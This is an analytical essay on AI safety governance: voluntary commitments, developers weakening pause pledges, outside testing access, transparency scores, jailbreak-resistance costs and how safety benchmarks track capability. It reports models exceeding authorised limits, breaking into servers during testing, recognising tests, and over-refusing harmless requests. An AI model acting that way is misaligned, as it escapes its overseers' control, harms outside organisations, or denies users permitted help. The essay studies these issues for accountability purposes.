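In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering matters such as testing, security and research on social risks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these down into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on what it had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. The lowest average for any topic was 17%, for protecting model weights,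 the files a thief would need to steal a model, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which does not prove that the company broke it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. They have good reasons not to disclose details of their security, and some of the 11 do not mainly develop models. Still, the researchers showed that, more than a year after most of the companies had signed, the public could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

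The Seoul commitments are easier to check because signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracked the original 16 signatories and found in February 2025 that most, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every component, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

xAI also breached its framework, under which it was supposed to share evaluation results. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, published in August. This broke no formal commitment, because they had only ever been in a draft, but it means that a check of Grok 4 against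 the final version would find nothing wrong.

Such a check can go wrong with other developers too, because they often don't identify the changes they make. Zhu compared each revision with the developer's own account of it. For 64% of material changes, a reader of that account would not learn that the specific commitment had changed and in which direction. If a vague mention of the general area is enough, the figure falls to 30%. On the stricter standard, developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings, against 52% of strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, and the people who write these accounts may be keener to describe what they have added. Either way, a developer that loosens a commitment before acting against it will seem to have complied.

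### The pledges to pause

The most demanding commitment in a safety framework is to stop developing or deploying a model. At Seoul, companies agreed to do this if they could not keep the model's risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Anthropic had already made a similar commitment in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protection in place before its models reached the next capability level.

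Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will follow the more demanding recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It has also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and safety goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

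Anthropic's (2026) main reason was that the total risk depends on all developers together. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time the trials finished. One company alone may also be unable to provide some of the protection that future models would need. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

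Anthropic's old pledge was less absolute than it sounded. Version 2.2 already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was pushing ahead, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who took significant responsibility for the change notes that the company could always revise the policy. The employee also concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

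Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of moving the goalposts, and wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Some of the weakened pledges now depend on what competitors do. For example, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows the company to justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models, which the previous version did not. The reviewers want Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore what they removed.

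Anthropic has a good case about the pause itself because, as the earlier example of three developers showed, a pause by the most careful one barely reduces the total risk. But a pledge to pause can do good long before anybody pauses. Anthropic says its old policy led it to build stronger safeguards because it had to treat them as requirements for launching models. If a launch no longer depends on the safeguards, the pressure to finish them in time may be weaker. Anthropic hopes that public goals will create similar pressure, but it is too early to tell whether they will.

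Stelling and colleagues point out that when developers' promises depend on what competitors do, one developer that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the others. Suppose each new model may carry up to 10% more risk than the riskiest one already on the market, because an increase of that size seems tolerable. After ten releases that each add the full 10%, the permitted risk is 2.6 times what it was at the start.

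### The pauses of August and September 2026

Developers paused some work in 2026, several months after Anthropic had dropped its pledge. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several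 weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, when it paused nearly all training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use in which they could operate tools. It would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

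These pauses are evidence that the companies respond to failures, but they don't show that safeguards work, because containment had failed before each one. OpenAI's training pause in August came after its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers, and Anthropic's came after its models had breached real organisations during tests. OpenAI's September pause followed further incidents. The companies' response still has some value, since a less careful company might have carried on.

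The decisions about Astra on 7 August and about GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence. In both cases OpenAI acted on a warning about an unreleased model, and for GPT-6.1 Astra it gave up a planned launch. That is roughly how a framework is supposed to work. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could tell whether the framework required these decisions or managers chose to be careful, because managers can choose differently next time.

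The number of pauses is a poor indicator of safety because it rises both when developers become more cautious and when their models cause more trouble. The share of serious warnings after which a developer paused, and how long it took to do so, would be more informative. Measuring this would require developers to disclose the warnings they did not act on.

The pauses are relevant to the argument about competition. OpenAI stopped part of its work for weeks without any agreement that its rivals would stop too, and still began to roll out Astra on 3 September. Evidently, one company can withstand a short pause on its own. But the pledges that developers have weakened might have required a pause of a year or more, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows that a company could survive that.

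### Does following a framework lower the risk?

The evidence is weakest on whether these frameworks reduce risk. Bengio and colleagues call their effectiveness uncertain, and Stelling and colleagues have to assume that a better framework means less risk in order to say how much higher scores would matter.

The best example comes from Anthropic. Its old policy set a standard for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, Anthropic developed filters for users' questions and the model's answers, and it activated this level of protection in May 2025. Anthropic says the policy gave it the incentive to do so, which is plausible because the requirement came before the filters. But this is a company's account of its own policy, and Anthropic might have built the filters anyway. Other developers have introduced similar filters. Anthropic regards this as a sign that its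 policy influenced them, but they could equally have noticed the same danger themselves.

Comparing developers with and without frameworks would not settle whether frameworks improve safety. The two groups also differ in funding, country and how open their models are, and a company that already cares about safety is more likely to write a framework. A record of the releases that a framework delayed or changed, with tests of the safeguards before and after, would be more convincing evidence.

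An effective framework can lower only the risks it covers. If those risks make up 60% of a developer's total and following the framework halves them, the total falls by 30%. Most frameworks cover two to four kinds of risk, and they are weakest on loss of control, the risk that the incidents behind the 2026 pauses brought to attention.

### What outside audit could add

An auditor can check whether a company followed its procedures, whether its safeguards work, or whether it identified the right risks. Developers' promises mostly concern procedures. At the time of SaferAI's study, Anthropic had committed to an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review can show whether the company follows its framework, but not whether following it makes anyone safer. G42 had committed to annual external audits of its compliance, and OpenAI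 had not committed to an audit of whether it follows its framework.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers embed third-party evaluators. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators who work inside a company could see models before release, unpublished test results, and warnings that managers ignore. They could therefore supply much of the missing evidence on whether companies follow their safety frameworks, and some of the missing evidence on what effect the frameworks have. Their usefulness will depend on how much the company lets them see and how much they are free to publish. They may also be less independent if they need the company's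 goodwill to keep their access.

Later that month, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). SaferAI's study had found these measures lacking. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only OpenAI's and Naver's scored above 25% on a board committee for risk.

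But the accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and none of the four leading developers without a published framework signed it. The White House commitments of 2023 were also voluntary, and Wang and colleagues concluded that their main flaw was having no way to monitor them or to tell the public what companies had done. The accord would avoid that flaw if it produced public audit reports, but might not if it produced only auditors.

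Auditors also need a fixed standard, because otherwise a company can pass an audit by quietly weakening its commitments. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The closest existing practice is publishing a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Only Anthropic does this, and it has done so for five of its seven revisions. It did not publish a marked-up copy of the revision that removed the pledge to pause.

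## Who tests AI models and what they publish

A capability threshold has no effect unless somebody tests whether a model has reached it. Good testing would be useful even if every result were alarming, so it makes sense to examine how people test before what they find.

### Four aspects of testing

Testing practice has four aspects, and one can improve while another gets worse.

- *Amount* is how many models people test, for how many risks and with how many tests.
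- *Independence* depends on who pays the testers, who chooses the tests and who decides what to publish.
- *Depth* depends on what testers have to work with: their access to the model, their time, and their tools, including computing power.
- *Disclosure* is what the public learns about the methods and results.

Here is an invented developer that tests two models a year apart.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
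|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 20 | 60 |
| Outside groups | 1 | 3 |
| Time for each group | 30 working days | 5 working days |
| Version tested | Filters switched off | Filters switched on |
| Published | Methods and results of every test | A two-page summary |

The developer can truthfully say that it ran three times as many tests and invited three times as many outsiders. But the outside groups had a total of 15 working days instead of 30, and none of them could find a weakness that takes two weeks of continuous work to uncover. Because the filters were on, the groups also learned little about what the model would do for someone who got around them. Readers of the summary cannot check any of this.

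Testers sometimes get deeper access. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release with the company's cyber filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute grades developers on testing, but each grade combines the four aspects. Its reviewers consider six things, including tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard the developer tries to draw out a model's full ability, and whether outsiders test the model before release. In July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

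A fail may mean that a developer tests little or publishes little. Chinese rules, for example, require security assessments before a company offers a generative AI service, although the institute notes that no binding national rule there explicitly addresses the risks of frontier models. The institute relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies tell it.

### What developers disclose

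Developers publish far more results from capability tests than from safety tests. Stanford HAI checked which results developers had reported for seven leading models on nine benchmarks of general capability and nine of safety and responsible AI. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models.) Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results and 5 of the 63 safety results. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5.

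The 5 out of 63 measures how well the public can compare models, but it is a poor measure of how much testing goes on. Stanford HAI points out that developers run their own safety evaluations but rarely report them on benchmarks that outsiders could use for comparison. Anthropic's long system cards, for instance, describe many tests that have no counterpart in other companies' documents. Developers may also have a good reason to skip the shared benchmarks on the list, since most date from 2024 and one from 2021.

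*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their main models as of May 2025, awarding a point for each of 100 kinds of information that a company disclosed. Some of these kinds of information concern testing.

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
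| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating a risk test | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and capability tests | 0 |

The last row matters because a model that saw the questions in training may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

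Wan and colleagues offer a commercial explanation for the pattern. Good capability results help sell a model, while a published risk could help somebody sue the company. If they are right, developers will not publish more risk results just because they run more risk tests.

### Why the transparency index fell in 2025

The index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. Only part of the fall from 2024 to 2025 reflects companies becoming less open.

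For the 2025 index of 100 indicators, the researchers wrote 55 new ones, reworked 36 and left only 9 unchanged. Some criteria became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but it must now list the capabilities it specifically optimised the model for in the later stages of training. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as asking for only the five largest sources of data. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition, said that later versions would adjust the indicators as the industry changed. These adjustments keep the index relevant but make its average scores hard to compare between years.

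Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI joined the group of companies in 2025 with scores of 26, 32 and 14. Without them, the average would have been 45.7, so their addition accounts for about 5 of the 17 points lost.

The number of companies that sent the researchers a report on their own practices also fell, from 14 in 2024 to 7 in 2025. Wan and colleagues had to search for public information about the other six companies assessed in 2025, which included Anthropic and Mistral. Missing reports cannot explain every drop in score, because Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted reports in both years and still lost 2, 6, 14 and 29 points respectively.

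Some companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training. Companies also became less likely to describe the stages of training and the purpose of each.

The drop therefore reflects both less disclosure and changed criteria, and the published scores do not show how much each contributed. A loss of 2 or 6 points could easily come from the new criteria. Meta's score fell by half, which is harder to explain that way, especially since IBM rose to 95 on the new criteria when no company had scored above 85 on the old ones. The researchers could have separated the two causes by also scoring the 2025 disclosures on the 2024 criteria.

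The earlier rise also needs careful interpretation, because in 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports. Companies responded by making new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. This was a real gain in openness, but the request prompted it. The same effect appeared in 2025, when companies' scores rose by almost 10 points on average after they saw drafts and sent corrections or further information. Such requests also help to explain why 8 of the 13 companies now describe how they protect model weights, a subject on which Wang and colleagues had found little public evidence.

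The average also does not represent frontier developers. The top three places went to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses. Eight of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index also appear in this one, and they average only 30. The ninth, Z.ai, did not respond to the researchers.

### Who gets access before release

Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets them. The UK institute gets early access under voluntary agreements with the main developers, but such agreements proved fragile in September 2026.

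Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving the institute access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before its release. Similar American bodies did get access. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold the new models from the institute temporarily. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, according to The Indian Express.

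Some of this is on the record and some comes from unnamed sources.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| No organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1 at its release | The institute's director, in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, citing Anthropic |
| The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release | The director, in the same letter |
| Anthropic's decision pointed to a wider protectionist shift | UK officials cited by the Financial Times |
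| The White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold the later models until US authorities had tested them | Unnamed sources cited by Politico |
| The institute had lost access to frontier models more widely | Ministers never confirmed it |
| The institute is testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan, publicly |

The reported White House request is more than a rumour, because an unnamed senior US official defended it to Politico as the policy for "every new frontier model". But neither company had answered ITPro's questions by the time it published. The request was for a delay rather than a refusal, which could explain how the institute had been able to test Astra. A delay can still cause much of the same harm, because a test that starts after release cannot influence the decision to release.

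The only model Narayan named in his announcement was Google's, so the announcement does not establish that the institute had received Mythos 5.1 or the models that followed it. He said he was very confident that testing would continue, but also that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Losing one tester makes flaws more likely to be missed, even when another remains. If two institutes work independently and each has a 50% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 75%. If the American institute works alone, it has to run many more tests to reach 75%, and it may keep missing a flaw that its methods are not designed to find, even as an official count of tests rises.

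### How testing can grow while knowledge shrinks

A test becomes less informative when nearly every model passes it. Stanford HAI reports that most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, a widely used set of safety benchmarks. A developer that adds another test like this has more results to publish but learns very little from them.

Tests of dangerous capabilities have the reverse problem, because a high score is the worrying result. Anthropic found that a model that passes quick biology tests may or may not be dangerous, so more tests of that kind add little. The Future of Life Institute also writes that models have saturated some benchmarks for their most dangerous capabilities, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to show further progress.

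Testers may also have less time for each model. For example, an institute with 12 testers has 156 person-weeks available in a quarter. If developers release twelve models in that quarter instead of four, the time available for each falls from 39 person-weeks to 13, and the institute could miss flaws that it would have found with more time. Outsiders cannot easily establish whether test windows are shrinking. None of the 100 indicators in the transparency index covers how long outside testers had.

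Models that recognise tests add to the problem, because running more tests they can recognise does not show how they behave when they detect no test.

### A biology trial and its delay

Answering some questions requires studies with people rather than benchmarks. Whether AI helps a beginner do dangerous laboratory work depends on what the beginner asks, whether the answer is right, and whether the beginner can carry it out by hand. The most direct way to find out is to give a model to some beginners but not others and watch both groups work.

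In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. They assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety filters. Participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

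The participants had five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions on laboratory methods, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

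This is only partly reassuring about mid-2025 models. So few people finished that the main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers would have needed more than 500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. To get more out of the data, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after the fact. Its best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

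Benchmarks had suggested a larger effect. Hong and colleagues note that leading models already outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. A developer that relied only on those tests would probably have overestimated how much its model could help a beginner, so the expensive trial provided information that more tests of that kind could not.

The trial's results also came late. The sessions ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the results appeared almost six months later, on 18 February 2026. The models were among the best available when the trial began, but by December 2026 they were about a year and a half old. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by October 2026.

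The delay makes the result harder to apply to current models. Newer models may well help beginners more, and if so, the trial understates the present risk. But the participants used models without filters, so the trial may overstate what an ordinary user could get from a well-protected product. The details of where AI failed may stay useful longer than the headline figures. When participants tried to assemble DNA, for example, models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. Researchers can quickly check whether a new model still makes such mistakes, and if it doesn't, they have a reason to repeat that part of the trial first.

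### What a yearly record would contain

To tell whether testing is improving, observers would need the same information about every frontier model each year, including the models that no outsider tested. Leaving those out would make the industry seem more careful than it is.

| Aspect | What to record for each model |
|---|---|
| Amount | Risks tested, number of tests, and any tests dropped since the previous year |
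| Independence | Who tested and who paid, their other ties to the developer, and who could block publication |
| Depth | Version tested, whether safeguards were on, working days, computing budget, and the start date |
| Disclosure | Methods and results, and what the testers had to leave out |

The start date should be compared with the dates of the model's release and its first wide use inside the company. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before that use becomes widespread. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a model can do damage before any customer has access to it.

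For human trials, the record should state how old the models were when the results appeared. A core set of tests should stay the same from year to year. When a test has to change, researchers should run the old and new versions side by side for a year to avoid a break like the one in the transparency index.

The most useful summary would be a share, such as the percentage of frontier models that an independent group tested for at least ten working days before release. If 6 of 15 models met that standard one year and 9 of 30 the next, the number would have risen by half while the share fell from 40% to 30%.

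Parts of such a record already exist. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition and added only two, and its survey now covers outside testers' financial and governance ties to the developer. But answering is voluntary, and xAI, which answered the previous survey, did not answer this one.

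## What safety test results show

The usual argument from test results that newer models are safer has three premises: newer models score better on safety tests, the tests measure safety, and models behave in use as they do in tests. If all three are true, each use of a newer model is less likely to go wrong, but total harm could still rise as use grows.

### How long safeguards hold out

Testers can measure a safeguard by how long an expert needs to defeat it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading systems released six months apart. Defeating their safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes for one and more than 7 hours for the other. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

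That is a generous reading, because the figure comes from only two systems and from one of the subjects that developers defend best. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that, in the institute's work, experts needed 5 hours to jailbreak models for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The institute warns that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and kinds of misuse people measure.

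No system withstood the institute's testing. How much seven hours of protection helps depends on the attacker. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, an expert's bill would have risen from about $17 to $700. That might deter a curious amateur but not an organised criminal group. An expert who succeeds can also share the method with others, who can use it until the developer fixes the weakness.

In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI reported a different result in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found 448 general ways past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 past those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,200.

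Two models withstood FAR.AI's systematic outside test. But the test used only a basic set of attacks, and FAR.AI cautions that a model that meets its standard is not necessarily secure. The institute's experts could devise new attacks, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

FAR.AI's subtitle for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". If attacking each of the two strongest models costs $14,200, the average across all four is about $7,200. Doubling that cost for the strongest two would raise the average to about $14,300, but an attacker who can choose among the four would still pay only $58 to attack the weakest.

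This applies only to harm that the weakest model can help with. When only the best-protected models have a dangerous ability, their safeguards can delay cheap, widespread access to it. The UK AI Security Institute sees this delay as a main benefit of safeguards, since governments and companies can use the time to prepare.

Developers' own risk ratings have not improved steadily. Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low" and the risk from its successor, Opus 5.5, as "low", one step higher. Anthropic had already made the same change for Mythos 5.1 because of uncertainty, so the higher rating is only weak evidence that Opus 5.5 behaves worse than Opus 5.

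### How much of a safety score is really capability

The second premise is that the tests measure safety. A more capable model understands questions better, knows more facts and makes fewer mistakes, so it may do better on a safety test without any work on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, set out to measure how often this happens. Their title is a name for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. The method has three steps:

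1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test so that its scores had the same average and the same spread.
2. They used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. A model's value on this combination is its capability score. The combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results.
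3. For each safety test, they ranked the models from least to most safe and compared this ranking with the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

As an example of a high correlation, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The 12 tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low.

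| Test | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
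| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite attempts to get around the refusal | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

On around half of the safety tests, scores closely tracked capability. ETHICS, for example, tests whether a model can recognise what is right, not whether it acts accordingly. On the tests at the bottom of the table, more capable models did worse. In 2024, someone would have concluded that more capable models were safer if they judged by TruthfulQA, and less safe if they judged by WMDP.

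Developers sometimes report the wrong kind of test. The bias test BBQ includes questions whose answers are not in the text, so a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. It also includes a second set, for comparison, where the text does contain the answer. Results on this second set had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported them as a measure of safety.

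The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also depends on accuracy. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Suppose one model always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Another model always states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, which gives 0.0475. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second model's score is less than a quarter of the first's because it gives more right answers. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between the Brier score and accuracy, but only 20.1% when they measured calibration error alone.

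#### Removing the capability component

Ren and colleagues stop at correlations, but one can go further and subtract the part of a safety score that capability predicts. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that, across many earlier models, the best prediction is:

predicted safety score = 20 + 0.6 × capability score

| | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 50 | 80 | +30 |
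| Safety score | 52 | 67 | +15 |
| Predicted safety score | 50 | 68 | +18 |
| Safety score minus prediction | +2 | −1 | −3 |

The newer model scores 15 points higher, but a model of its capability would normally gain 18, so its developer has no grounds for claiming that special safety work produced the gain.

The newer model may still be safer to use. If a model gives fewer false answers about medicine because it knows more medicine, its users benefit just as much as if a safety team had trained it to be careful. Ren and colleagues accept that this kind of safety will probably keep improving as models grow, and recommend that safety researchers work on problems that growth will not solve. A high correlation with capability is therefore a reason to doubt that safety work caused the improvement, but not necessarily that the improvement is real. The more serious problem is that more capable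 models also have more dangerous knowledge, so the risk to users from mistakes can fall while the risk to everyone from misuse rises.

These correlations are now dated. The 2024 chat models behind them ranged from half a billion parameters to more than a hundred times that size, and such a wide range makes it easier for a test to track capability. Among today's frontier models, which are closer together, the same test might rank models quite differently. WMDP also measures only a model's knowledge and doesn't test whether a safeguard would stop the model from revealing it.

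### What later studies add

The UK AI Security Institute compared models' capability with their resistance to attacks and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. This low R² fits the weak correlations for jailbreaks in 2024. The institute concludes that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort and money the developer puts into it. Resistance to attack is one of the more informative safety scores because a developer can't expect to improve it just by training a bigger model. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out, for example, it led on capability but trailed on the Center for AI Safety's risk index, which averages six tests of hazardous behaviour (*AI Safety Newsletter #66*).

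Some evidence suggests that resistance to attack is also a general property. In a competition to attack AI models, the US standards agency NIST found that attacks that worked on more robust models were particularly likely to also work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. This pattern would not be expected if each model had its own random set of vulnerabilities.

But fixed tests lose this value as they age. NIST describes models' growing robustness to known attacks as a key challenge for benchmarking, since a model can resist every attack on a published list and still fail against a new one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page marks that widely used test as saturated, based on results for 81 models. Those results come from a version that presents 400 harmful requests directly, while the original HarmBench disguised the requests with 16 methods of attack. A nearly perfect score on the direct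 version means that a model refuses undisguised requests, but an attacker who is refused will probably disguise the next request.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found problems well beyond the overlap with capability. They argue that test designers should borrow from established risk management, work out what a test cannot measure, and use better probabilistic measures. The chance of harm depends on how closely the test questions resemble what people ask, how often they ask it, and what they can do with the answer, so a score of 98% on a safety test doesn't mean a 2% chance of harm.

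### Refusing the harmful and answering the harmless

A model can get a perfect score for refusing harmful requests by refusing everything, but it would be useless, and people would switch to a less careful model. A model should answer safe requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a test that combines such requests with similar ones that are unsafe, but marks this test as saturated too.

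The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026, is a newer attempt to measure both the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attacks. The harmless requests cover the same subjects as the harmful ones, so a model can't do well by avoiding a whole subject. The final score is a weighted average of the two shares that gives more weight to refusals.

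The weighting affects the ranking. The next table averages the scores of invented models, first with 70% of the weight on refusals and then with equal weights.

| Model | Refuses harmful | Answers harmless | Score at 70/30 | Score at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 70.0 | 50.0 |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Cautious | 98% | 75% | 91.1 | 86.5 |
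| Balanced | 90% | 92% | 90.6 | 91.0 |

The cautious model leads in one column and the balanced model in the other. Neither ranking is wrong. If a single harmful answer could contribute to a massacre, it makes sense to accept many needless refusals to prevent it. For milder harms, the balanced model may be the better choice. To judge whether models are getting safer, readers need to see the two rates separately, because a model could raise its score just by answering more harmless questions.

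Artificial Analysis deliberately started its index with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. It also leaves deception, flattery of users and harmful use of software tools for later versions. Artificial Analysis introduces the index with recent incidents in which models pursued their goals with harmful side effects, but a test of refusals does not cover such behaviour, because a model can refuse every request for a weapon and still delete a colleague's files to finish an ordinary task.

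For the index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with any filters those services apply, but runs open-weight models on its own computers without separate filters. Part of any gap between the two groups will therefore come from the filters rather than the models' training. This comparison is fair for judging misuse, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filter off. But an open-weight model's score may overstate the danger for a business that adds good filters of its own.

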